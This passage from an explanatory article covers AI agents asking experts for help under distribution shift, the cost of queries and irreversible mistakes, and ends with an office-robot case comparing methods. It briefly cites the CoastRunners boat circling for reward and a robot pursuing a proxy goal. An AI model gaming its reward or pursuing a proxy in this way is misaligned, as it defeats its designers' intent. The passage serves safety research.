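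To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained policies on the test levels to decide when to ask, which a developer normally couldn't do. These policies did far better than all the other methods. One policy, given the game's image, asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, given only the first agent's internal representation, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. This second policy had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

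This suggests that the first agent's network didn't represent the coin, which the agent had never needed to recognize during training. A method that relies on the agent's uncertainty can't detect a change in something the agent doesn't represent.

### The price of a question

Without a penalty for using the expert, the best policy would be to hand over the whole task. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtract α·R̄ from the reward for each step on which the expert is in control. R̄ is the average reward the expert earns per step, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty.

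Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. At α = 0.5, each step the expert takes deducts 0.05 points, so an agent that hands over the whole task keeps 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5 points. An agent that uses the expert for only 20 steps and still earns 10 points keeps 9. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task keeps 0 points.

The agent has to learn when to ask without access to the expert or the new situations. To choose between policies, the researchers simulated both by having a deliberately undertrained agent play the novice and the fully trained one play the expert. This requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do after training. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of policies trained with the real expert on the test tasks.

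Advice can cost more than it is worth. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports these returns for agents that could buy advice from a language model, after subtracting its price:

| Policy | Smaller task | Larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Asks selectively | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Always asks | −1.38 | −0.45 |

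On the larger task, asking for advice didn't improve the return at all. In another experiment, the researchers moved the goal halfway through training, so the earlier advice was no longer useful. By then the agents had used all but about one of their questions. A developer who expects conditions to change should therefore reserve some questions for later.

Language-model agents that write software face a similar trade-off when a request is vague. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levels off or declines as an agent asks more questions, while the burden on the user grows. Users could more easily answer questions about observable behaviour than questions about a program's internal state. *LHAW* (2026) measures the improvement per question. If four questions raise the success rate from 40% to 60%, for example, the improvement is 5 percentage points per question.

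### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent can't learn by trial and error if the first error is fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor before it acts. The agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and it tries to maximize the product of these chances. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each round, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

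"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor follows a rule from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. In that case, both the agent's regret and the share of rounds on which it asks can shrink towards zero.

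*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to environments where actions can have permanent effects. Its agent also transfers what it learns between similar states. The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grew with the square root of the number of steps, for instance, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%).

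This guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. If the CoinRun agent's representation leaves out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle and one with the coin at the end can look alike to the agent, and transferring advice between them would be a mistake.

### The office robot under each method

The table shows how each method would affect the three ways in which the office robot could fail Ada.

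| Method | Ada leaves badge 417 on the hook | A trained policy still goes to her old desk | Badge 417 now belongs to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Can help if the robot can also recognize Ada | No effect on a policy that has stopped learning | Can show that "Ada" and "the badge holder" both fit the proxy |
| GIFT | No help if the program labels the badge "Ada" | No effect on a policy that has stopped learning | May treat Ben as a suitable substitute |
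| Uncertainty discounting | Helps only if the estimates or annotators disagree | No help, since the reward is already correct | Helps only if the estimates or annotators disagree |
| Asking for help | Helps if the situation looks unfamiliar | Helps if the robot asks before it settles at the desk | Probably no help, because the radio signal is unchanged |

Inverse reward design can also make the hook problem worse. If the robot learned to wait by the hook during training, the method would treat the waiting as evidence of what the designer wanted. The same would happen with the circling boat in CoastRunners. The designer has to look at the behaviour and reject the proxy before the inference begins.

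GIFT is poorly suited to objectives about one particular person. It replaces an object with another that serves the same purpose, which works for art supplies. If it inferred that the robot should "bring tools to engineers", bringing them to Ben would satisfy the objective as well as bringing them to Ada.

For Ben's badge, inverse reward design and asking for help would work better together. The robot has no reason to ask based on the radio signal, but it does if its posterior is split evenly between Ada and the badge holder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior. Here the robot would need to ask only, "Should I stay with Ada, or with whoever wears badge 417?" Ideally it would ask before Ada leaves the firm, which it can do only if its designer included both possibilities in the prior.
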